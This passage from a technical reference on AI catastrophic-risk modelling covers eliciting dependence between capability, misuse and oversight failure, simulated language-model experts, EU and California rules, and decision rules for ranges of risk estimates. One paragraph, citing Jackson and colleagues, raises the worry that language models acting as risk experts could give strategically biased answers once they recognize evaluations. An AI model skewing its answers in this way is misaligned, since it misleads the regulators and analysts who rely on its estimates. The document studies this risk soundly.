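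Strong safeguards lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points without the capability and by 1.2 points with it. A single overall estimate would not reveal this interaction.

Asking an expert for several related probabilities also lets the analyst check for contradictions. If an expert puts P(C) at 0.5, P(M) at 0.2 and P(M given C) at 0.5, then the probability of C and M together is 0.25, which is impossible because it exceeds P(M). The expert has to change at least one answer.

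Experts may also interpret the same condition differently. "If a capable system exists next year" could mean that the expert learns such a system exists, or that someone creates one while everything else stays the same. In the precise shared-cause model, where the pace of AI progress affects both capability and misuse, learning that a capable system exists raises the probability of misuse from 20% to 26%, while creating one by intervention leaves it at 20%. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore give different answers, and the analyst might mistake this for a disagreement about misuse.

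### Filling large tables from a few answers

A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ conditional probabilities. With five parents, an expert must answer 32 questions about a single variable, and experts tire long before they finish a whole network. Several methods estimate these probabilities from fewer answers by assuming how the parents' effects combine.

The noisy-OR model suits an effect that has several possible causes. For each cause, the expert gives the probability pᵢ that it would produce the effect by itself. A further probability p₀, called the leak, covers causes that the model leaves out. Then

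P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₖ)

where the product includes only the causes that are present. Suppose oversight can fail because of a staff shortage (0.1), a software fault (0.2) or an unfamiliar type of AI system (0.15), with a leak of 0.02. If all three problems occur together, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.40. Four answers have filled eight rows, and with five causes, six answers would fill all 32.

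A noisy-OR model assumes that each cause works independently, so it can't represent two causes that are much worse together. The first Bayesian network for the running example had such a pair. Oversight failed 4% of the time with neither C nor M, 10% with C alone, 4% with M alone and 30% with both. A noisy-OR model fitted to the first three figures would predict 10% with both, because M has no effect alone. The estimated chance of harm would then fall from 0.045 to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015.

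Ranked nodes represent variables with ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert gives each parent a weight and chooses a spread for the child variable. The child then follows a bell curve with that spread, centered on the weighted average of its parents and cut off at 0 and 1. If a child and its five parents have three levels each, the full table needs 486 probabilities, while a ranked node needs only five weights and a spread.

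For example, suppose the quality of oversight depends on staffing and software, and staffing has twice the weight of software. If staffing is low (centered on 1/6) and software is high (centered on 5/6), the weighted average is 0.39. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the quality of oversight has a 35% chance of being low, a 62% chance of being medium and a 3% chance of being high.

An analyst who averages the two values assumes that good software can make up for poor staffing. That assumption is wrong if nobody is available to read the software's warnings, and the analyst should then base the curve on the lower value instead. The analyst can easily catch such mistakes by asking the expert directly about one or two rows that the formula has filled. The best row to check is the one in which everything goes wrong, because it often contributes most to the risk and the formula usually has to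 extrapolate to fill it.

### Asking about correlations

When the variables are amounts, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, the analyst may need a correlation. Few people have a clear sense of what a correlation of 0.6 means, so it helps to ask a question about probability: "If the number of attackers is above its median, what is the chance that the damage per attack is also above its median?" With a Gaussian copula, an answer of q implies that

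correlation = sin(π × (q − 0.5)), with the angle in radians

| Answer | Implied correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.81 |

Small differences between answers produce large differences in the correlation. An expert's hesitation between 60% and 80% could mean anything from a weak correlation to a strong one, and a credal set can include the whole range. The median question also does not cover extreme cases, so a second question about the worst 10% of values would help the analyst choose a copula.

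With more than two variables, correlations that are judged separately may be inconsistent with each other. For example, if one variable has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other, so an expert who judges them unrelated has contradicted their earlier judgements.

One solution is to ask experts for a variable's correlation with its first parent, then for its correlation with the second parent when the first is held fixed, and so on. If the dependence among the parents is already specified, any answers between −1 and 1 are consistent with each other, and k parents need only k answers. Later questions are harder to picture, however. Few experts could easily say how damage relates to attackers' skill among years with the same number of attackers and the same quality of defenses.

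### Turning several answers into a set

Experts rarely agree, so an analyst building a credal set must decide how it should reflect their disagreement. Suppose three experts put P(F given C and M), the chance that oversight fails against someone misusing a capable system, at 0.10 to 0.30, 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.25 to 0.60. A fourth expert, who joins later, thinks oversight is excellent and gives a range of 0.02 to 0.08. The chance of harm in the table again assumes a probability of 0.15 that C and M occur together.

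| Method | Range from three experts | Chance of harm | Range from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the lower and upper ends | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Envelope (everything from the lowest value to the highest) | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.015 to 0.090 | 0.02 to 0.60 |
| Intersection (values that every expert allows) | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.038 to 0.045 | none |
| Values that at least two experts allow | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.030 to 0.060 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

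The intersection contains the true value if every expert's range does, and it then uses all their knowledge, but a single overconfident expert can make it wrong or empty. The envelope contains the true value as long as at least one expert's range does, but adding experts can widen it and never narrow it. Averaging always gives a range, which changes only moderately when an expert is added, but that range may miss the true value even when one of the experts is right.

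Because dependence is so poorly understood, the envelope seems the safest starting point, with the two-expert rule as a check on how much one person's opinion matters. Averaging is especially misleading when experts disagree about the direction of an influence, because opposite effects can cancel, as they did in the average over causal graphs.

Analysts who average experts' judgements should average the experts' whole joint distributions rather than separate table entries. Averaging the entries separately loses the information that one expert gave all the high answers, as does drawing each factor from a different expert in a simulation.

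None of these methods accounts for whether the experts formed their opinions independently, and Dempster's rule assumes that they did. Three experts who have read the same report may agree closely, and the intersection of their opinions would look like strong evidence even though it reflects a single source.

### Simulated experts

The problem of shared sources is most serious when the experts are language models. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe recognized that modelers want to use language models because few people understand both AI and a field such as virology or cyberattacks, and those people's time is expensive. Asking them a full set of questions about dependence would make the shortage of expert time worse.

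The evidence on simulated experts is mixed. SaferAI's simulated experts gave much smaller estimates of the increase in harm than its human experts did. Murray and colleagues found that the two groups' estimates were close for probabilities but differed more for quantities, such as the number of attackers. The gap in total risk grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. The simulated experts' estimates also showed less uncertainty, especially for the most capable AI systems, where human experts were least sure. Jackson and colleagues cite a study by Selby and colleagues in which language models gave informative estimates but favored well-documented contexts and were inconsistent across models.

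A simulated expert's agreement with human experts doesn't establish that it is accurate, because the experts disagree with one another and nobody knows the true values. Agreement is also little evidence that it has the dependence right, since it could give reasonable separate answers about C, M and F and still be wrong about how they are related.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives some idea of how many independent opinions a group of models provides. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For people, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. The formula used earlier for panels of reviewers converts these figures into an effective number of independent forecasters:

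| Panel | Correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Any number of models | 0.77 | at most 1.3 |
| 9 people | 0.2 | 3.5 |

The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The three models are now old, but they came from three companies, so the five roles that SaferAI gave to a single model probably share at least as many errors.

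In a risk model, it would be safer to count all the roles played by one language model as a single expert. The envelope of their estimates will usually be too narrow, and the intersection will look precise mainly because the estimates share a source. Where human estimates exist for a similar scenario, an analyst can use the gap between the human and simulated estimates to widen the simulated range.

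Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since modelers would be asking AI systems to judge the risks of similar systems. A model that overlooks some of its own abilities might also leave them out of the risk estimate. As models become better at recognizing evaluations, their answers could also become strategically biased. Jackson and colleagues don't think these problems rule out simulated experts, but they call for validating them and combining them with human oversight.

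Modelers could begin by asking human and simulated experts the same questions with known answers, then measuring how strongly the errors correlate within each group. ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems, provides some of the infrastructure for this, but it doesn't yet target the technical questions that AI risk models depend on.

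## Deciding with a range of risk estimates

Suppose a regulator forbids releasing any AI system whose chance of causing a certain harm within a year exceeds a fixed limit. In the shared-cause credal network for C (the system can give dangerous help), M (someone attempts misuse) and F (oversight fails), that chance is between 0.56% and 5.7%. If better oversight halved every failure probability in the network, the range would fall to between 0.28% and 2.8%. The table compares both ranges with three invented limits.

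| Limit | Current oversight (0.56% to 5.7%) | Better oversight (0.28% to 2.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Range lies below | Range lies below |
| 5% | Range crosses the limit | Range lies below |
| 0.5% | Range lies above | Range crosses the limit |

If the whole range lies on one side of the limit, the decision is the same whichever distribution in the set is right. If the range crosses the limit, the evidence is inconclusive, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The regulator compares the upper end of the range with the limit if the developer must show that the system is safe enough, and the lower end if the regulator must show that it is too dangerous. With a limit of 5%, the system with current oversight fails the first test and passes the second.

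A developer judged by the lower end of the range benefits from running fewer evaluations, since one that was never run can't raise the estimate. Using the upper end instead gives the developer a reason to gather evidence, but also to add convenient assumptions. Treating C, M and F as independent, with the same marginal ranges, gives an upper end of 3.3%, which would pass. Dropping the causal graph and assuming nothing about dependence gives 16.8%, which would fail, and even with better oversight it would fall only to 8.4%. A regulator who uses the upper end therefore has to examine the assumptions behind it as closely as the number.

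### What the EU and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it, and notes that Meta did not. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them under the Act.

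Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimates may be in words or numbers, such as a range of percentages paired with a range of damages in euros. But signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable mainly by sorting models into tiers. They must define these tiers by capabilities and may add risk estimates. A tier defined by capabilities alone includes C but not M or F, so a developer can apply it without comparing the probability of harm with a limit.

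The Code's "safety margin" is its closest thing to a rule for ranges, and it must account for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. The measures on estimating and accepting risk don't specify the size of the margin or which end of a range to use. A margin can easily be too small. For example, the precise version of the shared-cause model gave a 2.2% chance of harm. Doubling that for safety gives 4.4%, which is under a 5% limit even though the range extends to 5.7%. Signatories must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold, and assumptions about dependence would fit naturally there.

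California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It sets no probability threshold for "material". Large developers must publish a framework that describes their own capability thresholds, along with summaries of their risk assessments and the results. These requirements don't cover how to report ranges, so a developer could report a range, a single number or a verbal description.

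SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. A developer that calculated a range of 0.56% to 5.7% and published only the lower figure might therefore violate the law. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation.

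*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law leaves so much to companies because policymakers risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. The law is therefore meant first to produce more evidence. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that California went further on November 18, recommending legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

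Such standards could settle how to treat a range that crosses a limit. Until they do, developers decide. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers make many such choices, including when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as choices, and proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible. The choice of which end of a range to act on would belong in that taxonomy. The EU's AI Office could also ask developers which end they act on. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, and some of them concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring.

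Jackson and colleagues argue in their paper on cyber threats that thresholds should be quantitative even when the estimates are uncertain, so that people can tell when a system is approaching a threshold. This seems right, but a numerical limit also needs a rule for how to compare it with a range of estimates. Without one, two developers with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions and both claim to comply.

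### Comparing options within each distribution

Many decisions are choices between options, and comparing the options' separate risk ranges can mislead. The ranges for current oversight (0.0056 to 0.057) and better oversight (0.0028 to 0.028) overlap, but this doesn't by itself show that the safeguard could fail to help.

In this example, better oversight always lowers the risk. If the true chance of harm with current oversight is 0.0056, better oversight lowers it to 0.0028, and if it is 0.057, better oversight lowers it to 0.028. The two ranges overlap because the highest risk with better oversight is above the lowest risk with current oversight, but those two figures assume different distributions. Subtracting one range from the other also mixes distributions, and gives a change in risk anywhere from a reduction of 0.054 to an increase of 0.023. The correct method is to calculate the difference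 under each distribution first and then take the lowest and highest results, which gives a reduction of between 0.0028 and 0.028.

This works only if the same unknowns affect both options in the same way. If better oversight made a developer confident enough to release the system twice as widely, and misuse attempts doubled as a result, the benefit would disappear under every distribution. The analyst has to build such reactions into the model before comparing the options.

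### Five decision rules

Suppose a developer has five options and the harm would cost $1 billion. The chance of harm from a release with current oversight is p. The options and amounts are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Option | Value without harm | Chance of harm | Expected value if p = 0.0056 | Expected value if p = 0.057 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with current oversight | 20 | p | 14.4 | −37.0 |
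| Release with better oversight | 18 | p/2 | 15.2 | −10.5 |
| Limited release | 6 | p/5 | 4.9 | −5.4 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel the system | −15 | 0 | −15 | −15 |

With a single value of p, the developer would choose the option with the highest expected value. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected values, and there are several ways to extend the rule:

- Worst-case expected value (also known as Γ-maximin): choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
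- Hurwicz: give the lowest expected value a weight w and the highest a weight 1 − w, add them, and choose the option with the largest total.
- Interval dominance: reject an option if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other option.
- Maximality: reject an option if some other single option has a higher expected value under every distribution.
- E-admissibility: keep an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution.

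| Rule | Options left |
|---|---|
| Worst-case expected value | Delay |
| Hurwicz, w below about 0.59 | Release with better oversight |
| Hurwicz, w above about 0.59 | Delay |
| Interval dominance | All except canceling |
| Maximality | Better oversight, limited release, delay |
| E-admissibility | Better oversight, delay |

Interval dominance rejects only cancelling, which always loses 15 while delay loses nothing. It keeps release with current oversight because that option's range overlaps with the others. Maximality rejects release with current oversight because better oversight costs 2 but saves 500p, which is at least 2.8 under every distribution in the set.

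Maximality keeps the limited release, but E-admissibility rules it out. The limited release beats delay when p is below 0.03 and beats better oversight when p is above 0.04, so no single option is better than it at every value of p. It is still never the best of the five options, because better oversight is best when p is below 0.036 and delay is best above that.

A cautious developer might still prefer it, since it can lose only about half as much as the full release with better oversight. It would also show how people try to misuse the system, and the table does not include the value of that information. Maximality seems the safer way to draw up a shortlist, because it rejects an option only when the developer can name a better one.

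The two rules that pick a single option rely on an attitude toward uncertainty that the evidence doesn't supply. The Hurwicz rule at least makes that attitude explicit: to choose delay, a board would have to put a weight of about 60% or more on the worst case. Both rules use only the ends of each range and ignore anything in between.

### Choosing what to study next

An analyst can often see which unknown matters most by fixing one at a time at a plausible value and recalculating the range, which risk analysts call pinching. In the running example, the marginals are exactly 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and the dependence is unknown, so the chance of harm is between 0 and 0.1. The table shows the effect of fixing different links at their values from the first Bayesian network in this reference.

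| What the analyst learns | Range for harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.1 |
| P(M given C) = 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 |
| P(F given C) = 0.16 | 0 to 0.08 |
| P(F given C and M) = 0.3 | 0 to 0.06 |
| P(F given M) = 0.235 | 0 to 0.047 |
| P(M given C) = 0.3 and P(F given C and M) = 0.3 | 0.045 exactly |

Learning how capability affects misuse doesn't narrow the range on its own. The analyst then knows that C and M occur together in 15% of cases, but the 10% of cases in which oversight fails could still all fall inside that 15% or all outside it. The most useful single study would measure how often oversight fails when someone attempts misuse, because it would cut the upper end of the range by more than half. But an analyst should also fix links in pairs, because a link that doesn't narrow the range alone can do so alongside another. In the last row, learning how capability affects misuse removes all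 the uncertainty that remains once the analyst knows how often oversight fails against misuse of a capable system.

Nobody knows a study's result in advance, so the analyst has to try other values of P(F given M) too. If it turned out to be 0.5, every oversight failure would coincide with an attempt at misuse, and the upper end would stay at 0.1. The study would have been worth doing, but it wouldn't have narrowed the range.

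The same method works for the entries of a credal network. Fixing the failure rate of oversight under fast progress at its midpoint of 0.18 narrows the range for harm by 43%. Fixing misuse under fast progress at its midpoint instead narrows the range by 33%, fixing the pace of progress narrows it by 21%, and fixing capability under fast progress narrows it by 14%.

Width is only a rough guide, though, because a study is useful only if it could change the decision. If the limit is 5%, any of the first three results would bring the upper end below it, so the regulator might as well commission the cheapest of the three studies. The developer's choice between better oversight and delay is harder, because the best option changes when p reaches 3.6%, and none of the four results would settle it alone. Learning the midpoint values for both oversight and misuse would lower the upper end to 3.0%,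 making better oversight the best option under every distribution.

### Ranges that are too wide, and worst cases that are too remote

A range can be correct but too wide to guide a decision. When the dependence is unknown, the upper end of the range is the smallest marginal probability, so a developer could meet a limit of 0.1% only by showing that at least one of C, M or F has a probability below 0.1%. Hardly any capable system could meet that limit, however good its combination of safeguards.

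A wide range is much less of a problem for comparing options than for deciding whether to release the system at all. Better oversight beats current oversight whenever p is above 0.4%, so an analyst who knew nothing else about p could still recommend it. The critics are right that the range leaves the release decision open. A single number would settle it, but if that number came from a prior over an unmeasured correlation, the choice of prior would determine the decision.

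Worst-case rules do produce a decision, but remote possibilities can determine it. Suppose the upper end of the range for p were 3.7% instead of 5.7%. Delay would be better than a release with better oversight only if p were above 3.6%, and then by at most $0.5 million, while at lower values the release could be better by up to $15 million. The worst-case rule would still lead to delay. If the range is set to cover every expert's opinion, adding one pessimistic expert could reverse the decision.

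The rule also guards only against harms listed in the table. Suppose delay would let a less careful rival take over the market, and that rival had up to a 2% chance of causing the same harm. The worst-case value of delay would then be −20, and the rule would select the limited release.

Defenders can reply that the rule guards against the worst plausible distribution, which is much less extreme than guarding against the worst outcome, as Abraham Wald's minimax rule does. The minimax rule would reject every release in the table, because each could cause the harm. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) places both rules in one family with two settings. One setting controls how well a distribution must fit the data to stay in the credal set. The other controls how much weight bad outcomes get, using the conditional value-at-risk, the average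 loss in the worst share τ of cases.

The two settings deal with different problems. With better oversight, the chance of the $1 billion harm is between 0.28% and 2.8%, so the average loss is between $2.8 million and $28 million. If a developer looks only at the worst 5% of cases, the average loss in those cases is 20 times as high, between $56 million and $570 million. Focusing on those cases reflects aversion to large losses, which would apply even if the developer knew the probability exactly. The width of the range reflects uncertainty about that probability.

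Löhr and colleagues tested their method on classification, on data that differed from the training data, and on reinforcement learning. It avoided decisions with very large losses, and its average performance fell only slightly. However, it builds the credal set from training examples that resemble the current case, and the set widens as such examples become scarcer. There are no such examples for an AI catastrophe, so the set would include every distribution and the method would reduce to Wald's rule. The work supports combining the two kinds of caution, but the set for a catastrophic risk would have to come from another source, such as expert judgment or a causal graph.

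### Should probabilities be sharp?

In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga argued that rational people must have precise probabilities, because no good decision rule exists for imprecise ones. He imagines two bets on some claim, offered one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain, so it seems irrational to refuse both.

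A person with a single probability p for the claim never refuses both bets. The first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and the second has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4, so at least one is always attractive. But if the person's probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value could be as low as −$5 for the first bet and −$7.50 for the second. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and considers each bet separately will refuse both. Maximality and E-admissibility permit refusing both but don't require it. Elga considers rules that would forbid it and finds each implausible.

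The philosopher James Joyce defended imprecise probabilities in the same year, arguing that thin evidence doesn't justify a definite number. This is a reason to use a range, but it doesn't show how to act on one. In 2014, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices, and that Elga's argument relies on requirements that are too strong.

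The reply is convincing for anyone who knows that both bets are coming, because they can compare whole plans. Taking both bets is worth $5 under every distribution and refusing both is worth nothing, so maximality rules out refusing both. Someone who doesn't know about the second bet may refuse both, but each refusal is reasonable given what they know at the time.

Regulators face a similar problem. One safeguard might be worthwhile only if fast AI progress weakens oversight, and another only if it strengthens oversight. A regulator who applied the worst-case rule to each proposal separately could reject both, although adopting both would reduce the risk in either case. Elga's bets are a good reason to review safeguards together.

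Planning ahead also helps when new evidence widens a range. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam et al., 2026) describes a simple AI agent that keeps some hypotheses in an unweighted set instead of averaging over them, and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent still counts the value its plan would have had in them, so its later choices stay consistent with that plan. A developer who reasoned this way would have no reason to pay to avoid a free audit, which was one of the puzzles about dilation. In an environment with probabilities it could not know, the agent had a smaller worst-case shortfall from the best possible choice than ordinary learning agents. The tests were small, single-step decision problems, so they don't show that the approach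 would work for something as complicated as regulating AI.

Elga's argument implies that decision-makers can't choose delay in one meeting and release in the next just because the evidence permits both, but it doesn't require risk analysts to invent a number for a dependence that nobody has measured. A regulator could use one working probability across a series of related decisions to keep them consistent, and still publish the range that the evidence supports.

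### Rules for developers who respond to them

A regulator also faces developers who know more about their systems than it does and can adjust their behavior to the rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses credal sets to study this problem. In its model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market, and its earnings then depend on how its system performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator wants terms under which developers expect to recover the fee if and only if their systems comply with the rule.

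Singh and colleagues prove that such terms exist only if the distributions of test results that break the rule form a credal set, although the set here doesn't represent anyone's uncertainty about harm. It has to be convex because a developer can mix two systems by sending each request to one of them at random. If both systems break the rule but their mixture doesn't, the developer can evade the rule without improving either system.

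Checklists often fail this condition. For illustration, suppose a rule allows safeguards to fail on at most 10% of biology tests and at most 10% of hacking tests. One system fails on 15% and 1%, and another on 1% and 15%, so both are banned. An equal mixture of the two fails on 8% of each and passes. A regulator could close this loophole by also banning every mixture of banned systems, but that would exclude honest developers. A system that failed on 6% of each kind of test would meet both limits but would still be banned, because a mixture of two banned systems could produce the same results.

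The theorem also matters for rules about dependence. Suppose a regulator requires two safeguards to fail independently, and each fails 10% of the time. In one system both fail together 2% of the time, and in another they never do. Neither system meets the requirement, but in an equal mixture of the two, both safeguards fail together 1% of the time, as they would if they were independent. A developer could meet the requirement by combining two systems that break it. A limit on how often both safeguards fail together doesn't have this weakness, because a mixture of two systems above the limit is also above it. Joint failures cause the harm, so the regulator loses nothing by limiting them directly.

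Singh and colleagues tested their approach on rules about fairness and about systems that rely on misleading features of the data. In both cases a regulator can observe many results. Regulators can't observe many catastrophes, so a rule about catastrophic risk would have to use stand-ins, such as how often safeguards fail under attack. The theorem would help the regulator write a rule about the stand-in that developers can't evade by mixing systems, but it doesn't show how closely the stand-in tracks the chance of catastrophe. The result also assumes that developers respond to expected profit. A company may give little weight to damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it, and the terms of a license can't easily change that.
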